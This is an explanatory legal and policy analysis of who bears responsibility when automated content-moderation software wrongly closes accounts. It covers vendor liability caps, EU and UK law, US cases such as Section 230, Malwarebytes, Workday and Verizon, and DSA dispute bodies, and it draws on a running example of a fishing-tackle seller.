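Vendors have a good argument that full liability would raise prices. If an update like this had a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, the expected annual loss would be $82,500. To cover all of it, a vendor would need to raise its $120,000 annual fee by more than two thirds, and many small platforms would probably go without the product.

Insurance wouldn't easily solve this, because one update reaches every customer at once. With 100 similar customers, the vendor would face losses of $165 million on annual revenue of $12 million. TaskUs, which is far larger, warns investors that claims could exceed its insurance. It has still accepted "high liability limitations or unlimited liability for some types of claims", so customers that are important enough can negotiate the caps.

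Vendors can also fairly object to paying for decisions they don't control, such as the marketplace's choice of threshold. A vendor with unlimited liability for wrongful closures would have a reason to lower all its scores, which would let more real ammunition through.

The case against caps is that they make prevention unprofitable for the vendor. Suppose that testing each update on this marketplace's own listings would cost the vendor $30,000 a year and cut the chance of the bad week from 5 percent to 1 percent. The tests would prevent an average of $66,000 in losses a year, so they are worth doing. But with a cap of $120,000, they would save the vendor at most $4,800 a year in payments. If the vendor also expected to lose $240,000 in future fees when the customer left, its savings would rise to $14,400, which is still less than half the cost of testing.

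Removing the cap would help, but not quite enough to cover the cost of the tests. The marketplace could then claim its own $450,000, and the tests would save the vendor up to $27,600 a year, including the future fees. The vendor's calculation would still leave out the sellers' $1.2 million unless somebody had to compensate the sellers.

A cheaper improvement would be a clause requiring the vendor to release updates in stages. If this update had reached a random 1 percent of sellers first, it would have closed about 20 accounts, and a check of those closures could have stopped it there. The marketplace has some reason to ask for such a clause, since it lost $450,000 too. It would have a much stronger reason if it owed the sellers for their week without income. Whether it does depends on the law and on its terms with them.

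## Who is legally responsible for a wrong decision

In the EU, a marketplace that wrongly closes a seller's account may owe the seller compensation. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users claim compensation from a provider that caused them a loss by breaching its duties under the Act. If a vendor's faulty update closed 2,000 European sellers' accounts, the sellers could try to recover their lost profits from the marketplace, but Article 54 would give them no claim against the vendor.

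Few sellers would hire a lawyer over $600, and any who sued would have to prove more than a mistake, even against the marketplace. Article 14 requires platforms to enforce their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, and Article 17 requires them to give reasons for each restriction and disclose any use of automation. A marketplace that tested the software, explained each closure and quickly reopened the accounts may have met those duties even though it wrongly closed 2,000 accounts.

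### Duties on the platform alone

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which transmit, temporarily store or host information that users supply. The marketplace hosts the tackle seller's listing. The vendor only scores her photo for the marketplace, so it has no duty under the DSA to give her reasons or hear an appeal.

UK law has the same structure. According to its official notes, the *Online Safety Act 2023* places its main duties on providers of user-to-user and search services. Under section 226, the provider of a user-to-user service is whoever controls who can use it. In this case that is the marketplace, even if a vendor's software triggered the closure.

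Ofcom holds services responsible for their age checks even when they buy the software from another company. In *Vet your vendor* (2026), a list of questions for services that use these companies, it expects regular due diligence and says that "ultimately it is your responsibility as the service provider" to make the whole process highly effective.

Under sections 71 and 72 of the Act, the largest platforms may also remove content or ban users only where their published terms allow it, and must apply those terms consistently, as LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) explains. These "Category 1" services have more than 34 million monthly UK users and a system that recommends content, or more than 7 million if users can also share each other's posts. Ofcom named eleven of them in July 2026. In draft guidance, it asks for terms specific enough that any user could judge what they prohibit,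 and suggests that services using automated moderation balance precision against recall and test the technology against benchmarks. Ofcom expects to make final decisions by mid-2027.

Specific terms would help the tackle seller in court. Section 72 also requires services to tell users they can sue for breach of contract if the service bans them in breach of its terms. If the terms prohibit ammunition and she sold fishing weights, she has a fairly simple case, but she may have none if they let the marketplace close any account it considers risky. Ofcom enforces the Act's other duties, and the Act gives her no general right to damages when a service breaches them.

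When every legal duty falls on the platform, users and regulators don't have to trace a chain of suppliers. However, liability caps in vendors' contracts usually stop the platform from passing the cost of a mistake on to the vendor.

### How a credit score became a decision

Data protection law can sometimes apply to the supplier of a score. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay loans by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court only as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

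OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the law.

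In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union examined Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. It found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions in the article:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
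- **Automation alone must produce it.** Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

A score is therefore itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court also reasoned that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

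Article 22 therefore forbids a company that produces scores from making such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The person must be able to contest the decision and get a human to intervene, and can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that this means an understandable explanation of the procedure actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

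### Applying the judgment to a closed account

The tackle seller's case resembles OQ's. Closing her account ends her contract with the marketplace. If the marketplace's software closes every account with a photo that scores above 0.98, the marketplace relies on the score at least as heavily as the banks relied on SCHUFA's. She may also lose much of her income. In *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, the ICO treats the automated removal of a video as significant when the person who made it depends on videos for a living.

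Unlike SCHUFA, which scored a person, the vendor scores a photo. Article 22 isn't limited to profiling, though, and the ICO notes that moderation usually involves personal data because the content is linked to somebody's account. A vendor that receives photos without names might still argue that it makes no decision about anyone. If the seller trades through a company, she also has to show that the closure affected her as a person, since the GDPR doesn't protect companies.

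The marketplace's reviewers also affect whether it "draws strongly" on the score. In the earlier example with 59,450 flagged posts, reviewers who judged each post themselves with 90 percent accuracy removed 23 percent of them, far from "almost all cases". Reviewers who accepted the flag half the time removed 61 percent, and reviewers who always accepted it would have removed every post. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one marketplace and as advice at another, and the vendor may not know which.

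### Vendors that act on instructions

The main obstacle to extending the judgment to moderation vendors is that they normally play a different role from SCHUFA. In its question, the Wiesbaden court described SCHUFA as a controller that passes its score to another controller. SCHUFA collects information about people for its own business and sells scores to many customers, whereas a moderation vendor usually works on one customer's data, under that customer's rules.

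The ICO regards an outsourced trust and safety vendor as a processor, even if it uses its own expertise to choose the methods and IT systems. The duties in Article 22 of the GDPR fall on controllers, so a seller would have to demand an explanation from the marketplace. The gap that concerned the Court of Justice is smaller here, at least in principle, because Article 28 requires processors to help controllers answer such requests. But a vendor that rents its model from an AI company may have little explanation to give.

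The vendor would become a controller if, for example, it kept its own record of sellers whose photos scored high on one marketplace and sold other marketplaces a risk score for each seller. That is very close to SCHUFA's business, so the judgment should apply with little adjustment.

A vendor that only writes the description of ammunition is harder to classify. The seller could argue that the vendor decided what the processing was for. The vendor could reply that the marketplace adopted the description when it chose the product. The ICO acknowledges that roles become harder to assign when AI or several organisations are involved, and its guidance doesn't settle this case.

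Article 82 of the GDPR makes even a processor liable for damages if it breaks a duty that the regulation places on processors, or acts outside the customer's lawful instructions. If the vendor and the marketplace are both responsible for the same loss, the seller can claim the full amount from either. But a vendor that followed its instructions badly may avoid liability, because the duty to keep personal data accurate belongs to the controller.

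Page ratings often involve no personal data. When a brand-safety vendor puts an article about swans in the ammunition category, it rates an article, and the newspaper that loses the income is a company. A video maker who publishes under her own name might have a better argument that personal data is involved if a vendor rates her whole channel.

### The new UK rules on automated decisions

UK law now differs from the EU GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, and the Act's data protection provisions are in force, according to a notice on the ICO's website. The ICO's guidance on automated moderation still describes the old article and its three exceptions.

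Under the new rules, a platform no longer needs one of those exceptions before software alone makes a significant decision, unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Otherwise, almost any ordinary legal ground for using personal data is enough. The platform must still tell the person about the decision, let her respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Confirming every flag without looking at the photo probably doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

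The Act did not write the SCHUFA ruling into British law. UK courts may consider the judgment, but it doesn't bind them because it came after Brexit. A British seller who wants to hold the vendor to these rules would have to persuade a court both that the score was a decision and that the vendor was a controller.

An error in a hash list may fall outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO says that software which only finds exact matches with material that people have already judged isn't necessarily making a decision, whereas a classifier or a perceptual hash usually is. This distinction makes sense if the list is right, but if a moderator added a harmless picture by mistake, someone who posts an identical copy may lose their account without the right to human review they would have if a classifier had made the error. The platform would still have to follow the rest of data protection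 law.

Negligence law offers little help to a seller who has no contract with the vendor. English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness unless the defendant had assumed responsibility towards the claimant. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held Spring's former employer liable for a careless reference that prevented him from getting work. A vendor's score is somewhat similar, because the vendor gives it to someone else and the seller is harmed. But Spring had worked for the companies that gave the reference, while the vendor has never dealt with the seller.

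### Section 230 and the makers of filters

In the United States, federal law protects platforms and suppliers of filtering tools from most claims over removed content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Many courts have applied this to removals as well as to posts left up, because deciding what to take down is part of a publisher's work. A separate clause, (c)(2)(A), protects good-faith efforts to restrict material the service considers objectionable.

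Clause (c)(2)(B) also protects those who give others "the technical means to restrict access" to such material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied the clause to protect a security company whose software had blocked another company's programs. A vendor that supplies a classifier to a marketplace could rely on the same reasoning. The tackle seller would then have no practical claim against either company, however careless the mistake was.

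The clause fits brand-safety vendors less well because their filters keep an ad off a page but don't restrict access to the page itself. Section 230's protection for publishers covers information that somebody else provided, while a page rating is the vendor's own statement. So a vendor sued over a rating would probably have to defend it as an opinion, which the First Amendment protects.

### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

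A dispute between two security companies shows where legal protection for filters can end. Malwarebytes, whose software finds and removes dangerous programs, classified two products from its competitor Enigma as "malicious", a "threat" and potentially unwanted. When users who had installed those products ran Malwarebytes, the software quarantined them. Enigma sued in 2016.

Goldman argues in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that Enigma's case against Malwarebytes should have ended quickly under *Zango*. Instead, the Ninth Circuit created an exception for filtering driven by "anti-competitive animus", meaning a desire to harm a competitor. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes's appeal. After the trial judge dismissed the case again, the Ninth Circuit revived it again and allowed Enigma to argue that Malwarebytes's labels were false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal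 law on unfair competition.

The June 2024 order in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* allowed that claim to proceed, along with claims under New York consumer law and for interference with Enigma's business. To decide whether the labels were advertising, the judge considered their setting, the product they named and Malwarebytes's financial motive. The labels appeared during a free trial, next to an upgrade button, and Enigma claimed that they scared customers into buying. Enigma also said it had received hundreds of complaints from users, some of whom thought the labels meant its products were malware. The order is the latest reported ruling, and it didn't decide whether the labels were false.

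Goldman objects to treating a threat warning as advertising, because the warning is the product itself. If showing the warning in a free trial makes it advertising, its legal status changes once the customer pays. He also expects security companies to stop flagging each other's software even when it deserves a warning. The objection about free trials is strong, but a rule that protected every label would let the maker of a dominant filter remove rivals' software from customers' computers.

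The exception doesn't help the tackle seller because the vendor doesn't compete with her. It might help a small moderation company if a larger one's filter blocked its website. It could also matter to publishers if a ratings company sold advertising space and gave its competitors' pages bad ratings.

A more recent ruling affects how long a lawsuit against a vendor can last. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, reports that in *California v. Meta* the appeals court refused to let Meta appeal immediately after a judge rejected its Section 230 defence. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, Techdirt's collection of posts on the law, explain that the court sees the section as a defence against liability, not as immunity from being sued. Both commentaries oppose the ruling because the cost of a long case can force a small company to settle even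 if it would eventually win. However, a longer case could give an affected party access to the vendor's records, which are otherwise almost impossible to get.

### A false report of child abuse images

William Lawshe, a customer of Verizon's cloud storage, brought one of the most direct cases of an affected party suing a vendor. Synchronoss, the vendor that provided the storage, compared customers' files with hashes of known or suspected child sexual abuse material. When it found a match, it sent a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which forwards such reports to the police.

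Lawshe said he had stored legal pornography showing adults. Two of his pictures matched the lists, where the center had tagged one as "apparent" abuse material and the other as "unconfirmed". According to his complaint, Synchronoss reported both without anyone looking at them, but stated in the second report that it had viewed the whole file and that the picture showed a prepubescent child. The police arrested him because of that report, and he later got the charges dropped.

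In *Lawshe v. Verizon Communications Inc*, the plaintiff sued Verizon and its vendor, Synchronoss, for defamation and for disclosing his private files in breach of the Stored Communications Act. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material and generally protects them from lawsuits when they do. In February 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided that this immunity covers only reports a company has to make. Nobody disputed that Synchronoss was a provider under this law, so the vendor had its own duty to report and could claim immunity itself.

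The court rejected the claims about the match tagged "apparent" because that tag was enough to require a report. It let the claims about the match tagged "unconfirmed" proceed, since that tag meant only that someone at the center had been unable to tell whether the picture was illegal. The alleged lie about having viewed the file could also defeat the immunity.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM”*, had mixed feelings about the ruling. Services face large fines if they fail to report and, before the ruling, had little reason to fear lawsuits from customers they reported wrongly, so they tended to report too much. But she doubted that services could manually check every uncertain match among tens of millions of reports a year. She added that human review might not have saved Lawshe, because if the people in the pictures were so obviously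 adults, it is hard to see why the police arrested him.

The parties settled in January 2026, and on February 2 the court granted their joint request to vacate its order, so the ruling is no longer precedent. Pfefferkorn welcomed that, although she noted that Amazon had recently admitted to over-reporting files found in its AI training data. The next person in Lawshe's position will have to argue immunity from the beginning.

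### Why most ratings are hard to call defamatory

The alleged statement that Synchronoss had viewed a file was a good basis for a defamation claim because a court could check whether it was true. Most ratings are less precise. If IAS rates a page "medium" for violence, a publisher that sues has to prove that the rating is a false statement of fact and not an opinion about where medium begins. Consortium News's failed lawsuit against NewsGuard shows how hard such cases are to win. In England, a company must also show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss.

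A classifier's "ammunition" label on a box of fishing weights sounds more like a false statement of fact. But the vendor sent only a probability, and only to one marketplace, which may not have told anyone else. The seller could argue that a score of 0.93 implies the vendor has reliable evidence. The vendor could answer that it gave an honest estimate, with a 7 percent chance of being wrong. A false-advertising claim looks even less promising, since a score sent privately between two computers isn't an advertisement.

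### Claims about a tool's accuracy

A vendor's claims to customers about its classifier's accuracy are advertising. The FTC can act against such claims when they are deceptive, even if the contract disclaims accuracy.

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC's complaint said that independent testing had found only 53 percent accuracy on general text. The model had been developed to classify academic writing. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC also alleged that another company, IntelliVision, lacked evidence for its claim that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The order against IntelliVision became final in January 2025.

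Perspective showed the same kind of gap between the vendor's tests and independent ones, so a moderation vendor that advertises one accuracy figure for every use could face a similar complaint. Advertising no figure reduces that risk, so the law also gives vendors a reason not to disclose accuracy. Neither order requires the vendor to compensate people its tool misclassified.

The FTC has also acted against a customer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for relying on a poor tool. Rite Aid used vendors' facial recognition software to identify suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted innocent shoppers after false matches. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, one vendor's contract expressly disclaimed accuracy, and Rite Aid had not properly tested the technology. The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. Like Ofcom, the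 FTC treated checking the vendor as the customer's responsibility. Platforms have more protection than Rite Aid did, because Section 230 doesn't cover how a shop's staff treat customers.

### Workday and the customer's agent

Employment law may let people sue a software vendor directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

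Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue that Workday's software disadvantaged protected groups and that Workday was the employers' agent. She found that, on the facts he alleged, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically and was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

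In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though the employer can't see how its software ranks people. An agent normally acts under someone else's control, and Chang argues that control in agency law means the right to intervene, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can switch features off, override a recommendation or end the contract. Chang would exclude vendors that supply only a database or similar tool without scoring anyone. Under Chang's test, a moderation vendor would also qualify as an agent, since the marketplace chooses the threshold and can reverse any closure.

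Under the GDPR, a vendor that follows its customer's instructions is a processor and avoids most of the duties, whereas under Mobley's theory, doing the customer's work under the customer's control makes the vendor liable.

Workday contests nearly every part of the case. In January 2026 it argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over policies that appear neutral but harm older people. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts have taken that view, though neither covers California. Lin rejected the argument. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin had again refused to dismiss claims against the company.

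The current dispute in the Workday case is about who can sue together. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of older applicants, and more than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse wider ones covering race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Members of the age group must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no such evidence for the overwhelming majority of them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

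Workday also says that the applicants' statements describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any claim based on rejection alone, but it doesn't show that the features had no effect. Most applicants fail to get most jobs, so a fair comparison would need rejection rates for similar people with and without the software. Applicants have much the same problem as the tackle seller, who can't tell from a closed account which vendor's software scored her photo.

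Even if Mobley wins, his theory won't automatically extend to moderation. It relies on federal employment discrimination laws that explicitly cover employers' agents. No comparable American law forbids a marketplace from closing an honest seller's account by mistake, so the theory gives no basis for holding a vendor liable as the marketplace's agent. The theory could matter more if a vendor's tool decided who saw or placed job advertisements.

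### Scam advertisements

People who lose money to a scam ad complain that the platform or its vendor approved something it should have stopped. The Online Safety Act contains duties on fraudulent advertising for the largest social and search services, and Ofcom published draft codes for these duties in July 2026. As with moderation, the duties fall on the service, and Ofcom's powers do not provide a system for repaying victims.

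In the United States, Section 230 often protects a platform from liability for a scam ad because the scammer created it. That protection may not apply when the platform breaks its own promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let Facebook users argue that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against scam ads, but held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim. A general claim that a service is safe may not be enough to avoid Section 230. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a proposed class action over fake investment apps, in which the plaintiffs accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe. The judge held that Section 230 barred their claims but let them file an amended complaint.

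### Who can sue whom

The table sets out the most plausible claims and what is most likely to defeat each of them.

| Claimant | Defendant | Legal basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU seller | Marketplace | DSA, Article 54 | A mistake alone may not breach the DSA |
| UK seller | Marketplace | Breach of contract | The terms may allow closure at the marketplace's discretion |
| EU seller | Vendor | GDPR, Articles 22 and 82 | The vendor is usually a processor acting on instructions |
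| US seller | Marketplace or vendor | Contract or negligence | Section 230, and the lack of any contract with the vendor |
| Publisher | Brand-safety vendor | Defamation | A court may treat the rating as an opinion |
| Competitor labelled a threat | Maker of the filter | False advertising | The label must be false and count as advertising |
| Customer falsely reported for abuse images | Platform and vendor | Defamation and privacy law | Immunity for required reports |
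| US job applicant | Vendor of hiring software | Discrimination law | Proving that the software scored the applicant and caused harm |
| FTC | Vendor | Deceptive claims about accuracy | The vendor may have made no specific claim |
| US victim of a scam ad | Platform | Breach of a promise to stop scams | Section 230, unless the promise was specific enough |

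## How a wrong decision gets corrected

Few people will sue over one closed account, so most depend on the platform to reverse its decision. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them the right to receive an explanation, complain to the platform and have an outside body review the decision. Under Article 19, platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets only have to provide the explanation. Small platforms are also the most likely to buy their moderation software from a vendor.

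### The statement of reasons

When the marketplace closes the tackle seller's account, Article 17 requires it to send her a statement of reasons. The statement must describe the penalty, the facts behind it and the law or term she supposedly broke. It must also disclose whether software found the photo or helped make the decision, and explain how she can challenge the decision. The article makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a seller may get no explanation if a classifier mistakes her listings for spam.

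The marketplace also has to send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the EU set up in September 2023, as *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) describes. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists every field. The tackle seller's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision on the account | Terminated |
| Account type | Business |
| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
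| Category | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products |
| Source | Own voluntary initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes |
| Automated decision | Partially automated |

The database has no field for the vendor, the model or the threshold. An optional "source identity" field describes whoever reported the content, but the database ignores it when the platform acted on its own initiative, such as when its classifier flagged a photo. The marketplace could name its vendor in the 5,000-character free-text field for the facts of the case, but it doesn't have to.

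The database also has no field for the result of an appeal, so a closure that the marketplace later reversed looks the same as a correct one. Researchers can still learn a lot about automation from it. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across Europe. But nobody can use the database to compare vendors. If one vendor's faulty update closed fishing shops on six marketplaces in the same week, the database would contain all the closures but nothing linking them.

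Adding one field for the detection system and its version, and another for any later reversal, would fix much of this. Platforms could object that naming the system would tell scammers which classifier to fool. A code that only regulators and approved researchers could match to a vendor would largely address that objection.

### The complaint to the platform

Under Article 20, the seller has at least six months to complain to the marketplace, free of charge. If her complaint shows that she broke no rule, the marketplace must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the marketplace can't make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

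The word "solely" still allows software to sort the complaints and recommend an answer. A reviewer who accepted the classifier's flag the first time can accept it again, because the article doesn't require the marketplace to send the complaint to a different reviewer or outsourcing firm.

Platforms reverse many decisions at this stage. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed the original decision at least in part in 39.1 percent of them. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total. The figures come from the companies' own reports, which have contained serious counting errors.

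### What the outside bodies decide

If the marketplace rejects her complaint, the seller can take it to a certified dispute body under Article 21. There are eleven, and all are currently free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). She has to find one that covers her marketplace.

Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews cases in Dublin, publishes some of the most detailed figures. It covers Meta's platforms, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and recently added Google Maps. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Meta-funded Oversight Board. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre can make a "default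 decision" in the user's favour.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them within its scope. It made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 |

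Users won 88 percent of all decisions, but only 59 percent of those in which someone looked at the content. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) reported that the centre had overturned more than three quarters of the platforms' decisions, a figure that included defaults.

The number of disputes is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 in the year to September 2026 and overturned 74 percent of the decisions it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

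### Why overturn rates are not error rates

The centre's overturn rate of 74 percent, like the reversal rate for platforms' own appeals, depends on who appeals as well as on how often the platform errs. Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated users who appeal, and b the share of rightly treated users who appeal. If every appeal gets the correct answer, then:

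overturn rate = (e × a) ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 20 percent of the wrongly treated users appeal and 1 percent of the rule-breakers do, there will be 1,000 valid appeals and 950 invalid ones. The overturn rate is 51 percent, about ten times the error rate. If the platform then makes appealing easier and 5 percent of the rule-breakers appeal, the overturn rate falls to 17 percent even though moderation is just as accurate as before. The overturn rate matches the error rate only when both groups are equally likely to appeal.

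The centre's figures also combine opposite kinds of error. About three quarters of the cases it reviewed in the year to March concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them. It overturned 63 percent of those decisions, compared with 52 percent of decisions to remove posts. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases about posts left up, and presumably chose strong examples. A change in the mix of cases may also explain part of the later rise to 74 percent. Fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes in mid-2026, and the centre had already been overturning 80 percent of decisions to leave suspected scams up, though that figure comes from only 45 cases.

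The category closest to the tackle seller's case is the removal of posts for offering restricted goods. The centre overturned 65 of the 100 such removals it reviewed, more than in any other category with a comparable number of cases. This suggests that platforms often misapply these rules in the cases people dispute, but it can't show how often they remove honest listings.

### Winning without getting the account back

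Platforms don't have to follow the dispute bodies' decisions, though the DSA requires them to engage in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three campaign groups' cases and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. For most decisions, the centre doesn't know what the platform did. TikTok accepted the centre's decision to restore a Romanian user's post and remove the strike against the account.

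Account closures are the hardest to review. By the end of March 2026, the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about closures, but it had received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned the closure in 35 percent of those, a smaller share than for posts. The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the closure, but some say they can't find it and others send something else, such as the user's profile text. In the remaining cases the user wins by default, but the platform can easily dismiss the result because nobody has examined the evidence.

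Google has supplied even less, giving the centre two of the more than 850 items it requested between October 2025 and September 2026. YouTube, which Google owns, had said in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two sides later signed a data-sharing agreement, so privacy is a weaker explanation for why Google supplied so few of those items.

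Decisions in the year to March took 65 days on average. A seller who makes $600 a week would lose about $5,600 in that time. The centre says it has since cut the average by two weeks.

Who pays for the review also affects platforms' incentive to improve. Sullivan and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which an outside appeal made moderation more accurate. Complainants paid a fee and got it back if they won, only the losing side bore the cost, and the result was binding. The final DSA made the decisions non-binding, and because users choose the body, competition has driven users' fees to zero. The platform now usually pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues write from experience with a working group of platforms, which would benefit from fewer disputes, but their point about incentives is sound, because a platform that pays for every case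 saves money by discouraging complaints as well as by making fewer mistakes.

Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a body launched in September, says platforms will pay for the decisions it makes against them. This gives platforms a better incentive, but the body hears only disputes about illegal content. According to the European Commission, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms of service.

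### The account closures at Meta

Facebook and Instagram accounted for more than 4,600 of the eligible disputes over closed accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Complaints about wrongful closures had become widespread by mid-2025, when the BBC reported that Instagram had falsely accused users of child sexual exploitation. Meta reopened several of the accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. The company admitted that a technical error had suspended some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

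Account closures continued in 2026. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) describes how Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, lost the Instagram accounts of his podcast and an equipment-hire project because Meta had closed a linked Facebook account. Meta's email gave no specific reason. When he clicked the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, although he hadn't sent any.

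PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg-based platform for artists, lost its page and then lost an appeal to get it back. Its founder, Ann Austin, paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises access to human support. She reached a person once, but that person couldn't help. Festivals began to question whether the project was stable, and some stopped replying.

Many of the reported cases involve queer or progressive accounts, and critics accuse Meta of censorship. But Meta also banned an English-learning page with almost a million followers for alleged fraud, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026), which summarises reporting that originated with the New York Times. Meta named no offending post and rejected the appeal. Activist groups are also more likely than small shops to know where to report a closure, so the published cases can't show who suffers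 most.

Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives the reasons the DSA requires. It says it closes accounts only for persistent violations or serious safety risks, but Soza Martínez had never had a post challenged before. Meta has promised human involvement in such appeals, but it didn't answer when she asked whether the system that closes an account also judges the appeal.

No common cause is known. The bug that Meta reported in late 2025 can't explain the complaints that began months earlier. Meta gave a fuller explanation of the highly publicised No Kings suspension in October 2026. According to Ballweber (2026), in *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte*, a spokesman said that Meta's AI had detected unusual activity on the account that suggested a bot. Dobler (2026), in *Instagram nahm das No-Kings-Konto vom Netz*, reports that Meta traced the suspension to a tool using Claude, Anthropic's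 AI model. Both could be true if the organisers had connected the tool to their account and its activity looked automated. Part of the cause would then lie outside Meta, but only for this one account.

MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" in June about account closures. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes another case about closures, which the board announced on December 2. The case concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture, so it may reveal more about Meta's procedure than about mistaken closures.

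On November 30 the European Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta users who challenge a decision will get a text box and will be able to attach up to three files. Until now they couldn't attach documents, for example to prove that a page was theirs.

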